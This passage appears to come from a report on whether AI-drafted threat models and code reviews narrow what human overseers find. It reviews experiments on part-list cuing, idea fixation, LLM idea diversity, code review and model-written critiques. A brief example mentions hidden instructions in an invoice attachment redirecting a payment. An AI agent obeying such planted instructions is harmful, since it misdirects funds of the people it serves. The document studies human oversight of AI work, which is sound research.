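The fault-tree experiments give good reason to expect that reviewers will underestimate what a draft omits and so stop looking too early. They are much weaker evidence that reading a draft prevents people from thinking of hazards they would have found alone. Several mechanisms could have that effect, and they lead to different predictions.

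### Part-list cuing

When people try to recall a list, giving them some of the items often makes them worse at recalling the others. Psychologists call this part-list cuing.

In *Self-paced part-list cuing*, Wallner and Bäuml (2021) had 144 students study 24 unrelated German nouns. After two minutes of arithmetic, the students had two minutes to recall 12 of the nouns, with the first letter of each as a prompt. A third first read the other 12 nouns, which stayed on the screen, and were told to use them as cues. Another third could display those nouns whenever they liked. The rest did not see them again.

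| Target words recalled | No cues | Cues at the start | Cues on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 49% | 37% | 47% |
| Second experiment | 52% | 42% | 52% |

The second experiment used 144 new students and let those in the last group request the cues in three batches. In both experiments, cues given at the start reduced recall by roughly a fifth to a quarter, and cues given on request made no reliable difference.

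Students who could choose waited about 50 seconds on average before asking for the first cues. To find out how far they had probably got by then, Wallner and Bäuml timed the recall of 48 other students who received no cues. Their progress closely followed the formula

share recalled after *t* seconds = 48.7% × (1 − e^(−*t*/25.9)).

At 50 seconds this gives about 42%, so most students had already recalled nearly everything they were going to recall. Late cues neither hurt nor improved recall compared with no cues. The students chose when to look at the cues, so the experiments cannot separate the benefit of a delay from the benefit of choosing.

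*The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) reviews three explanations for the loss. In blocking, the supplied items keep coming to mind and get in the way of the others. In inhibition, silently recalling the supplied items weakens memory of the rest. In strategy disruption, the supplied items upset the order in which a person had planned to recall the list.

Blocking and strategy disruption could both affect a review of the invoice agent. In blocking, a reviewer who tries to think of a new hazard might keep returning to forged invoices. In strategy disruption, a reviewer might have planned to follow an invoice from its arrival to the bank's confirmation of payment, and would have reached the slow bank server at the last step. If the reviewer instead goes through the draft's attacks in order, they may never consider that step.

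The distinction affects whether putting the draft away would help. In some experiments, researchers gave people cues during one recall test and removed them for a second. When people had formed strong links between the items while studying, their recall recovered on the second test, as one would expect if the cues had disrupted a plan. When they had formed few links, their recall remained impaired. A reviewer with a well-organised understanding of the system might therefore recover by closing the draft and starting again from the design.

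Cues can also help recall. Lehmer and Bäuml describe an experiment in which cues impaired recall a few minutes after study but improved it after 48 hours. The likely reason is that after a long delay people no longer have in mind the situation in which they learned the items, and the cues remind them of it. By analogy, a draft might impair the recall of a reviewer who has just read the design notes but help one who read them last week.

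Memory researchers have found a related effect in groups. People who recall a list together remember more than any one of them would alone, but less than the same number of people would if they worked separately and pooled their answers. The invoice example has the same ranking, with the parallel order first, the AI-first order second and the unaided reviewer last. The loss in groups disappeared after a long delay.

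Recalling nouns is very different from finding hazards. Semantic memory, meaning general knowledge, is closer to what a security engineer draws on, and *Part-set cuing effects in spatial memory* cites studies that found both impairment and improvement in it. But part-list cuing can suppress only what a person already knows. After reading the draft, a reviewer who once saw a payment system make the same payment twice might fail to recall it, but a reviewer who would have discovered that fault by tracing the code could still do so.

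### Time spent on the listed entries

Checking a draft takes time that a reviewer could spend looking for other hazards. If the invoice agent's reviewer has two hours and spends eight minutes on each of the draft's twelve entries, 24 minutes remain for that search. A reviewer without the draft could search for the full two hours.

Shaklee and Fischhoff studied how people divide their effort when an event may have several causes. People might gather information about all the causes before judging any, decide about one cause before moving to the next, or stop after deciding about one. In three of the five experiments, the researchers described an event, suggested two or three causes that could all have contributed, and added a fact that implicated one of them. Participants then chose the question they most wanted answered to explain the event. Because the researchers supplied the possible causes,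 the task concerns how people divide effort among listed causes, not whether they think of others.

A reviewer who settles each entry before moving to the next could run out of time before looking for omissions. Stopping at the first serious hazard they confirm would be worse. For example, a reviewer might confirm that hidden instructions in an attachment can redirect a payment. That flaw is urgent, and fixing it may make the review feel successful even though the reviewer hasn't yet looked for what the list leaves out.

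If the draft hurts reviewers only by taking up their time, then reviewers who get a separate hour to look for hazards it omits should find as many of them as reviewers who never saw it. If part-list cuing is also involved, they should still find fewer. Lost time cannot explain the drop in recall in Wallner and Bäuml's experiments, because reading the cues did not use up any of the two minutes for recall.

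### Presumed completeness

A reviewer may also stop searching because the draft looks finished. An AI can produce an orderly document with an entry for every component, and the reviewer may take the tidiness as a sign that someone has been thorough.

A list of failures can look complete and still omit a whole kind of failure. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the cables controlling several safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. An analysis could have listed each cooling system's faults separately without including a fire that disabled all five.

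The evidence that people overlook omissions because they presume a list is complete is weaker than the idea's plausibility suggests. If this presumption caused the error in the fault-tree experiments, making the tree seem less credible should have reduced the error, but Russo and Kolzow found no such effect. The students in 1978 also underestimated the missing causes, even though they were warned that the list was probably incomplete. These results suggest that a label such as "this draft may contain gaps" would do little to correct a reviewer's estimate of what is missing.

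However, a cover story in an experiment may be a poor substitute for months of using an AI whose drafts are usually good. A judged probability also doesn't show how long someone would keep searching. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of reviewers the same threat model, telling one that an experienced team had already approved it and the other that a trainee had written it in an hour, and recording how long each group searched. If presuming that the model is complete affects the search, the first group should stop sooner and find fewer omitted hazards.

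### Conformity and common ideas

Conformity is the tendency to reproduce features of examples in ideas that are meant to be new. The design experiments suggest that it can happen without people noticing. Perttula and Liikkanen discuss one explanation, unconscious plagiarism, in which people reproduce something they have seen and believe they thought of it themselves. A reviewer might add "criminals impersonate a supplier" to the invoice agent's hazards without realising that it restates the draft's entry on forged invoices.

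Perttula and Liikkanen doubt that this explains as much as other researchers have claimed. They cite a 2002 study by Landau and colleagues, in which people conformed less to examples when the conditions made them pay more attention to where their ideas came from. Landau and colleagues varied, among other things, whether the examples stayed in view. Perttula and Liikkanen infer that people who can still see the examples may be able to avoid copying them by accident.

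A reviewer who keeps the draft open can check whether an idea is already in it, but strategy disruption predicts that the open draft may also keep interrupting the reviewer's own line of thought. An experiment could let all reviewers read the draft, then take it away from half of them. Entries that repeat the draft would reveal accidental copying. The number of hazards each group found that were missing from the draft would show whether keeping it visible interfered with the search.

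Some apparent copying may only reflect which ideas are common. A reviewer who reads about forged invoices and then proposes another kind of forgery might have thought of it anyway. Perttula and Liikkanen's plant-watering experiment shows why a control group is necessary. One of their four examples used an electric pump. Students who had seen no examples used a pump to move the water in about 14% of their ideas, and students who had seen the pump example did so in about 9%. Without the control group, that 9% could easily have passed for copying.

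Devices that needed no power made up 61% of ideas in the group with examples and 48% in the group without. The first group may have copied the examples, but in such small groups a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

The same comparison works for hazards. If half the reviewers who read the invoice agent's draft propose another forgery, and so do half of those who never saw it, the draft has not caused any copying. To measure how many hazards reviewers miss because of the draft, judges should remove every hazard it contains from both groups' lists and count the rest.

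That comparison still doesn't show whether the draft narrows reviewers' search or checking it leaves them less time to search. A third group could spend the same time checking a draft for an unrelated system, such as a hospital's booking software, before listing hazards for the invoice agent. If these reviewers find as few omitted hazards as those who read the invoice agent's draft, the time and effort of checking probably explain the loss. If they find as many as unaided reviewers, something in the invoice agent's draft is the more likely cause.

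## Do ideas written by AI narrow the ideas people then have?

In the experiments described so far, people wrote or drew the examples. Since 2023, researchers have run similar experiments with ideas from AI. Most used tasks with no answer key, such as brainstorming, and models that are now well out of date. These experiments are better evidence of how people react to AI suggestions than of what a current model would suggest.

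### How many ideas people still have

*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) reports an experiment that counted people's own ideas separately from the list combining their ideas with the AI's. Seventy-five participants, nearly all of them informatics students, had ten minutes to think of ways to reduce food waste. About half worked alone. The rest could press a button as often as they liked to get three ideas from GPT-3.5, and could copy any of them into their list.

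People working alone listed a median of five ideas in three categories. With the AI, the median list had seven ideas in five categories, but people thought of a median of only four ideas themselves. As in the AI-first order of the invoice example, the list grew while people contributed less. The drop from five to four is tentative, according to the paper, because the effect was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect.

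The number of categories that people's own ideas covered did not differ significantly between the groups. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't measure how often people found what the AI had missed, because participants got credit for categories the AI had already covered. A reviewer who stays within the draft's categories may add little. No one merged the lists of people who had worked alone with a separate list from the AI, and the merged lists might have covered more than five categories.

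Some participants stopped trying. One wrote, "I didn't see the need to make an effort", and another described the session as more of a reading task than brainstorming. People who requested more AI ideas had fewer of their own, but the cause could run either way, because people who run out of ideas have more reason to ask for help. These accounts point to reduced effort and lost time at least as much as to narrowed imagination.

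La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, tested an AI that contributed without being asked. Ninety-six students on a Swiss bachelor's course worked in 23 groups on problems linked to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They typed ideas onto a shared board for about 15 minutes. Some groups saw each idea immediately, and others saw new ideas only at the end of each round. In half of the conditions, GPT-4o also added ideas, which were labelled as AI-generated.

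The AI's ideas scored 0.64 for originality on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.44 for the students'. But students who shared ideas live produced fewer of their own when the AI took part (−0.61 standard deviations, 94% interval −1.22 to −0.07). La Scala and colleagues suggest that the AI's ideas interrupted people's thinking. In the groups that worked in rounds, the number of ideas did not clearly change, but originality fell slightly, by 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval that just reached zero.

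According to the paper's abstract, exposure to AI ideas reduced both fluency (the number of ideas) and originality, but the clearest evidence for the two effects comes from students who worked in different ways. The drop in fluency also depends heavily on one classroom. Each of the four conditions had its own room, and students who shared ideas live without an AI produced far more than those in any of the other three. The analysis did not account for differences between groups, so an unusually talkative class could explain part of the result. Students who worked with the AI also rated the experience more highly, so a reviewer's satisfaction with a draft may be a poor guide to how well they search after reading it.

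### How closely people copy

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) adapted the 1991 design experiments in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*. Sixty people with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch avatars for a kind, intelligent chatbot. They all first saw an example, a friendly robot with 14 features that the researchers later looked for in the sketches. A third had no further help, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could generate pictures with Midjourney V4.

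The paper's statistical estimates imply that a typical sketch contained about 24% of the example's features when people had no help, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. There is strong evidence that Midjourney increased copying compared with no help, but only weak evidence that it did so more than image search, because those two estimates are close and their ranges overlap almost entirely.

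The other reported effects are less certain. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues write that people with the AI had fewer and less varied ideas than people with no help, but the intervals for both estimates include zero. The AI group drew 92 of the experiment's 277 sketches, almost exactly a third. Originality fell by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers call negligible.

The participants' prompts may explain some of the copying. Of 117 prompts, 44% contained a word from the written brief and 57% contained "robot" or a variant of "chatbot". Midjourney returned many images of robots, and 44% of its images resembled the example. Participants also tended to draw sketches that shared more features with the example after seeing images that did. This correlation does not prove that the images caused the copying, because someone already fixed on robots would both request and draw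 them.

A similar loop could affect a threat model. If the invoice agent's design notes include the assumption that the bank's server always answers promptly, a draft based on them may repeat it, and a reviewer who checks the draft against the notes will find that they agree.

Other participants avoided copying the robot but fixated on something else. One typed "goddess" and then drew three similar women's faces that closely followed the AI's pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. Their main score measured only similarity to the original robot, so it could not detect this. A reviewer who asks an AI for hazards unlike forged invoices might likewise receive an entry about leaked bank details, then list five more kinds of leak. In an experiment that measured only similarity to the first draft, that reviewer would appear to have avoided fixation.

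### Variety across many people

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, and its result was more encouraging. For *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, they recruited 844 volunteers, mostly through a newsletter for creative professionals and an online forum. Participants ranked a set of example uses for an everyday object, such as a tyre or a shoe, by creativity, and then suggested a creative use of their own. The ranking made the examples hard to skip. In the control condition, all six examples came from people. In the other conditions, some came from ChatGPT-3.5, and the researchers varied how many there were and whether they were labelled as AI-generated.

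The human examples were the latest ideas from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas passed along chains of 20 people. In the control condition, ideas grew more alike as each chain went on. Showing participants many AI examples counteracted this, and ideas across the whole condition were more varied than in the control. The difference was modest, at 0.26 without labels and 0.31 with them, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). Showing only a few AI examples had little or no effect. Individual ideas were equally creative in every condition, as scored by a language model trained on human ratings.

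Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people's ideas converge when they see only one another's, and that the AI's ideas disrupted this convergence. ChatGPT generated its ideas without access to the earlier answers in the chain, so those answers did not influence them.

### What might explain the differences

The experiments disagree partly because they compared AI with different things. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared AI examples with human ones and had no group that saw no examples. In the avatar experiment, people copied more with Midjourney than with no help, but hardly more than with image search. These results are consistent with AI ideas narrowing people's thinking about as much as other examples do, or less.

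That distinction matters for AI-drafted threat models because reviewers often start from last year's threat model or a standard checklist. For them, an AI draft might not narrow the hazards they find any further, and might even help. It could narrow them more for a reviewer who would otherwise have started from the design itself. The Swiss classroom experiment does not fit this explanation neatly, since all of its students could also see one another's ideas, and the AI's contributions were added to those.

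The experiments also measured different things. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked for only one idea per object, so they could not observe whether a person's later ideas stayed close to the examples. They measured variety across people, which can rise or fall independently of how many kinds of idea each person has. For example, if five reviewers each add two hazards after reading a draft, the team gains ten hazards if all the hazards differ, but only two if everyone adds the same pair.

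Another possible reason is how people used the AI. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that some earlier studies found less variety across people when they worked actively with a language model. They suggest that merely seeing AI ideas may have the opposite effect. People who write prompts can get their own assumptions back from the model, as the avatar designers did with robots. A reviewer who receives a finished threat model is closer to someone who merely sees AI ideas, but has to check every entry and then produce a list, which takes much longer than ranking a few uses for a shoe.

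The effect of the number of examples is harder to assess. Many AI examples increased variety where a few did not, but they appeared alongside human examples that had begun to converge. A draft with twelve attacks comes without human examples. The participants also weren't trained safety reviewers, and none had to find faults in a real system, so the experiments support only a moderate expectation that a draft will reduce what an overseer adds. The evidence that the overseer will write fewer entries is stronger than the evidence that those entries will be of fewer kinds.

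### Why drafts from one model resemble each other

Examples written by people vary from person to person, but many organisations may get their drafts from the same few models. *Examining and Addressing Barriers to Diversity in LLM-Generated Ideas* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compared 99 people with 99 separate runs of GPT-4o. Each person and each run produced ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time, with the earlier ideas still available. GPT-4o then sorted every idea by area of fitness, psychological need and product form, which gave 810 possible combinations. The 990 human ideas covered 206 of these combinations, and the model's 990 covered 88.

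Deng and colleagues considered two causes. One is fixation within a run. A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so an early idea for a device that tracks progress can lead to several more like it. The other is that people know different things, while every run draws on the same model. A vet and an artist asked to name an animal may think of different ones first, but two runs of one model are likely to begin with the same animal.

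To separate these causes, they compared ideas within a run with first ideas from different runs.

| Average number of different combinations | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ideas from one person or run | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| First ideas from ten people or runs | 9.2 | 5.9 |

The ideas from a single run were about as varied as those from a single person. Deng and colleagues therefore conclude that the model fixates about as much as a person does, but that its lack of variety comes more from overlap between runs than from fixation.

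The table also casts some doubt on how much the model fixates. Ten people's first ideas were more varied than ten ideas from one person, as expected if people get stuck on their own ideas. The reverse was true for GPT-4o. Seeing its earlier ideas may steer the model, but it also seems to help the model avoid repeating them. The comparison is imperfect because first ideas are probably the most obvious ones. Still, it suggests that someone who wants more hazards from a model should ask it to extend the existing list before asking for a fresh draft.

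Deng and colleagues also gave each run a different person's first idea, but the nine ideas that followed were no more varied across runs than before. If threat modelling works the same way, five teams could each give the model a different hazard to start from and still get much the same list.

### The same omission in many reviews

Suppose five companies each review a similar invoice agent with the same 20 hazards. As before, each draft contains 12 of them, and a reviewer who reads the draft first finds 12.5% of those it omits. If all five drafts omit the same 8 hazards, the chance that every reviewer misses a given one is 0.875⁵, or 51%. On average, about four of the 8 would go unnoticed at all five companies.

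| What the five teams use | Each team's coverage | Hazards that all five miss |
|---|---|---|
| No drafts | 50% | 0.6 |
| Unrelated drafts, read first | 65% | 0.1 |
| The same draft, read first | 65% | 4.1 |
| The same draft, if reading it did not narrow the search | 80% | 0.3 |

Each company that reads the shared draft first does better than it would have alone, so it has no reason to suspect a problem. But together the five miss about seven times as many hazards as they would without drafts. No company can warn the others about the duplicate payments, and a regulator who compares the five threat models will be reassured that they agree.

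The last row shows that overlap between drafts does little harm by itself. If each reviewer still found half of the hazards that the shared draft omitted, five reviewers together would find nearly all of them. The harm comes when drafts omit the same hazards and reviewers no longer find them.

These figures exaggerate the contrast in two ways. They depend on unaided reviewers missing hazards independently, but people with the same training share blind spots. They also depend on drafts being either identical or unrelated, but GPT-4o's runs overlapped only partly. Drafts about different code will also differ, but mainly in their details. A model that tends to list attackers and omit slow servers could do so for every company's code.

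### Making the drafts more varied

Deng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to give each run a persona by telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Ordinary personas, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised the number of combinations from 88 to 210, slightly above the human figure of 206, but they made the ideas within each run less varied. Personas based on well-known fitness entrepreneurs reached only 164.

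The second was a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a task in steps. The model first wrote ten short titles, then revised them to be bolder and more different, then expanded them. This made each run more varied. The next comparison uses 830 ideas per condition because one of the human groups was smaller.

| Method | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 197 | 83 |
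| List, revise, expand | 193 | 152 |
| Ordinary personas | – | 193 |
| Both | – | 248 |

The combination beat people by 26%. Part of the gain may come from producing all ten ideas at once, because the improvement over personas alone was smaller when the model wrote the ideas one by one. The same steps did not help people, so an instruction that improves an AI's draft may not improve the reviewer's search.

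Personas would be easy to try on threat models. A developer could request separate lists from the viewpoints of an accountant, a supplier waiting for payment and the bank's operations staff, any of whom might notice a duplicate payment. But Deng and colleagues measured variety, not quality. A prompt for bolder hazards could produce many that are impossible, and reviewers would spend time ruling them out.

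More recent evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed but not closed. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) first compared 200 product ideas from MBA students with 200 that GPT-4 wrote in 2023, all for student products costing up to 50 dollars. Potential customers preferred the AI's ideas, which made up 35 of the 40 best. But the AI's ideas were less varied as a set, and data from three earlier studies by other researchers showed the same weakness. When Terwiesch and colleagues compared versions and vendors, newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, but their ideas were still less varied than people's.

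They also found that personas, chain-of-thought prompting, design constraints and combining ideas from several vendors' models increased variety. The benefit of combining vendors may be limited, since Deng and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of more than 70 language models in which different models often gave similar answers. A company that uses one vendor's model to draft a threat model and another's to check it should expect the second model to add some hazards, but not as many as two independent experts might find.

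Generating more ideas also widened the range that the AI covered, which came close to the human level as Terwiesch and colleagues went from 100 ideas to 1,000. Even with 1,000 ideas, the AI rarely proposed some kinds of product that the students had thought of. Product ideas take little effort to discard, but a reviewer must check each proposed hazard. If threat models have similar gaps, a longer draft will take more of the reviewer's time and still omit the hazards that most need a person to find them.

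## What do code reviewers find when they start from an AI-written review?

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's code and comments on its problems before anyone relies on it. This resembles looking for hazards more than brainstorming does, because the reviewer has to find faults in a working system. Experimenters can also plant defects in the code and count how many a person finds that the AI-written review missed. A code reviewer has an advantage over someone checking a threat model, because most defects are on particular lines and the reviewer can read every line.

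### Starting from ChatGPT's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran the most direct test. They had 29 professional developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, review short Java or Python programs, such as a to-do list and a game of noughts and crosses. The researchers had planted 48 defects across 12 programs, including duplicated code, logic errors and documentation that did not match the code. They avoided very obvious defects, such as ones that crash the program.

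Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In one condition, they worked unaided. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which then ran GPT-4, and could delete, reword or add to its comments. In the third, they started from a review that covered every planted defect. The researchers had written that review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but presented it as automatically generated. Each condition produced 24 reviews.

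| | Unaided | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects in the review supplied (average) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted defects in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the review supplied | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues the reviewer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Distinct lines the group commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
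| Minutes per review (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review ended with the same share of the planted defects as those who had no help. The figures suggest that the reviewers with ChatGPT's review found perhaps one in seven of the defects it had omitted, but this estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average. In the invoice example, by contrast, the draft raised the total.

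The experiment was too small to establish that the two groups did equally well. ChatGPT's review had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero on the odds of finding a defect, after allowing for the program, the kind of defect and the reviewer's experience, but the margin of error runs from halving those odds to doubling them. If unaided reviewers find half of the defects, those given ChatGPT's review might find anywhere from a third to two thirds. Tufano and colleagues warn that the study may be underpowered and ask others to repeat it.

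The defects that ChatGPT omitted may also have been hard for people to find, in which case the reviewers would have missed many of them even without its review. The published data could settle this if someone checked how often the unaided reviewers found each omitted defect. That check is possible because every reviewer of a given program in this condition started from the same ChatGPT review.

### More issues, but minor ones

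Final reviews that started from a ChatGPT review listed about four more issues than unaided reviews. Tufano and colleagues asked two other developers to rate the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted defects averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only modestly, so the small gap between the last two averages means little, but the planted defects were clearly more serious than either other group. One planted defect that ChatGPT missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for base 16.

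A company that counted issues would therefore have concluded that the AI had improved its reviews by half.

### Did the reviewers look in fewer places?

Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers mostly focused on the places that the supplied review pointed out. Together, those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371 different lines, 23% fewer than the unaided group. In one Java program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them commented on, while three reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review raised three such issues.

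But this overlap would appear even if ChatGPT had no effect on where people looked, because reviewers kept 89% of its issues on average. Two people reviewing the same program therefore shared many comments. Individually, reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review commented on about as many lines as unaided reviewers. A better test would remove ChatGPT's comments from the final reviews and compare the places that people found on their own.

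Reading four comments on serious defects apparently did not reduce the number of other issues that reviewers found. Reviewers who received the complete review added an average of 5.6 issues, none of which was a planted defect. Unaided reviewers listed an average of 7.7. Roughly two of those would have been planted defects, since the programs had four each on average and the typical reviewer found half, which leaves about 5.7 other issues.

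ChatGPT's longer reviews may have narrowed what reviewers found. Reviewers who started from them added 4.7 issues, three fewer than unaided reviewers found. Some of that gap is harmless, because unaided reviewers will have found some of the issues on ChatGPT's list. If ChatGPT had listed 42% of what unaided reviewers found, the same share as for planted defects, this overlap would explain the whole gap. But the overlap may be much smaller. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 real code changes and found that ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that people had raised. With so little overlap, starting from ChatGPT's review would have led each reviewer to miss about two issues they would otherwise have found.

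### Time and confidence

People with a supplied review took about 15 minutes longer on average than those without one, though times varied so much that the difference could be chance. There is no sign that they assumed the list was complete and stopped searching early. Even the complete review saved no time, probably because people still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

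*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar experience at Meta. In a randomised trial in late 2024, an AI turned reviewers' comments into proposed code changes. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these proposals, because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when the company hid the proposals behind a click. Neither study shows that checking left reviewers less time to look for other defects, but a reviewer with a fixed two hours would have had to spend less time on something else.

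Reviewers' confidence hardly differed between the three conditions. Those who had found half of the defects were about as confident as those whose reviews contained all of them, so an overseer's confidence after reading a draft may reveal little about what the draft left out.

### Newer AI reviewers

GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the 42% is a poor guide to what an AI review would contain today. Code review products improved unevenly at first. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested GitHub's AI reviewer on code with known security flaws. The reviewer often missed critical flaws, such as those that let an attacker insert database commands, and mostly commented on things like style and spelling.

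A small test with Claude suggests that better models may still miss bugs that break a specialist field's conventions when the code doesn't hint at those conventions. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude first reviewed five short functions, each with one planted textbook bug, such as a mistake in the leap year rule. It found all five, although the functions' own descriptions helped, according to the paper. The next set of bugs broke specialist conventions, and Claude's detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the code gave any hint of the convention. One function estimated values between known rates using the wrong method for its field. In all five runs, Claude questioned whether the data were in order and then declared the function correct. A panel of four models from three families showed the same general pattern.

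The invoice agent's duplicate payment could be a fault of this kind. The code may look sound to anyone who doesn't know that this bank can complete a payment without confirming it in time. As AI reviews improve, the remaining omissions may increasingly depend on such outside knowledge. It would then be more important for people with that knowledge to keep searching, even though a better draft leaves fewer omissions to find.

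Developers on real projects also seem more selective than the participants in the experiment. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), project developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. This doesn't contradict the 89%, because adopting a change is a bigger commitment than leaving a comment in a review, but it does suggest that people who live with the results are less willing to accept what an AI proposes. Over 95% of the AI agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while human reviewers also commented on testing and asked questions to understand the change.

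These studies show what newer AI reviewers find, but not how often people then find what the AI missed. Recent experiments with people haven't measured this either. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten staff at a Swedish software company review one code change with an AI summary and list of concerns at the start, and another with an AI that only answered questions. The researchers designed the second version partly in response to Tufano and colleagues' finding. Most participants preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. However, the researchers did not count defects, and the Swiss classroom experiment suggested that preference is weak evidence of performance.

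Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% where it was complex, but scanned it no more closely. The researchers labelled code, not reviews, and did not measure how many faults people found. These results are still a reason to doubt that marking a draft as AI-written would make overseers search more thoroughly.

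*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), a test of AI code reviewers, relied on the 2024 experiment for its evidence that AI reviews redirect people's attention. The central finding still rests on 48 reviews, 24 with ChatGPT's help and 24 without.

### One comment from a colleague

An earlier experiment had more favourable results for seeing someone else's findings first. For *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to find bugs in one of two short code changes. Each change contained two bugs of one kind and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment, apparently from a previous reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers checked whether the developers found the other matching bug and the bug of a different kind.

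In one code change, the comment was about a bug that reviewers rarely look for, a crash when another part of the program passes in an empty value. Reviewers usually assume that the other part will prevent this. In the other change, the comment was about an ordinary logic mistake.

| Bug to find | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual kind, same as the comment | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
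| Different kind from the unusual bug | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Ordinary kind, same as the comment | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Different kind from the ordinary bug | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

Developers who saw the comment about the unusual bug found the second bug of that kind 62% of the time, compared with 12% for the others. The comment about the ordinary bug made no clear difference, presumably because they were already looking for bugs like it.

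Neither comment significantly reduced the number of people who found a different kind of bug. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as reminders and do not distract reviewers, and they see no reason in the data to hide them. They add that any harm would probably have been trivial even with many more participants.

That last claim is too strong. In both code changes, the developers who saw a comment did slightly worse at finding the other kind of bug. Across the two changes, 63% of them found it, compared with 71% of those who saw no comment. With so few people, the true difference could range from a loss of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 11. The result makes a collapse like the one in the invoice example very unlikely, at least after a single comment. But a loss of 10 or 15 points would matter to an overseer, and this experiment could easily have missed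 it.

### Why the two experiments differ

The experiments differ most obviously in how much people had to read. A single comment takes a minute to check and leaves nearly the whole session for other bugs. ChatGPT's reviews contained about nine issues on average, and reviewers had to make a decision about each one.

The reviewers also had different tasks. Those in the 2020 experiment read a colleague's comment and then wrote their own. Those who received ChatGPT's review edited it into a final version to submit. Editing may encourage people to judge the existing text, whereas people writing a separate review have to decide where to look. Products that ask users to correct an AI-written threat model give them an editing task.

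The comments also came from different sources, but neither experiment shows whether that matters. A developer might trust a colleague more than an AI, or assume that an AI, unlike a colleague, has read every line. Researchers could separate the effect of the author from the effect of the amount of text by showing everyone the same nine comments and telling half of the reviewers that a person wrote them.

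Finally, the experiments counted different things. Spadini and colleagues recorded whether people found another kind of bug, which is close to asking whether a reviewer who has read about twelve attacks can still think of a slow bank server. Tufano and colleagues recorded places in the code and the share of planted defects found. A reviewer could look only at the lines ChatGPT had marked and still notice a new kind of defect, or search the entire file for only one kind of defect.

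### Critiques written by models

Researchers at OpenAI have studied AI reviews for another purpose, to help people judge the output of language models more accurately. They trained models to write critiques and found a benefit in both of their main experiments.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid workers to list as many flaws as they could in short summaries of stories and articles. Workers who were shown eight critiques from a model, and could copy any of them, listed about 50% more flaws than unaided workers in roughly the same time. Some summaries contained a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Workers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

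False alarms do not explain this substantial gain. The person who wrote each misleading summary judged 71% of assisted workers' critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of unaided workers' critiques. However, assisted workers copied most of their critiques directly from the model. They copied about as many as unaided workers wrote in total, so they wrote only about half as many of their own. Some of this drop is harmless, as with ChatGPT's code reviews.

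The paper also reports "novel" flaws, meaning any flaw other than the deliberate one. Assisted workers listed 0.24 valid novel flaws per summary and unaided workers 0.18, a difference smaller than its standard error. These counts include flaws that people copied from the model, so they don't measure how often people found flaws that the model omitted.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out bugs in ChatGPT's coding answers. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote critiques of the same answers, either alone or starting from CriticGPT's text. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them.

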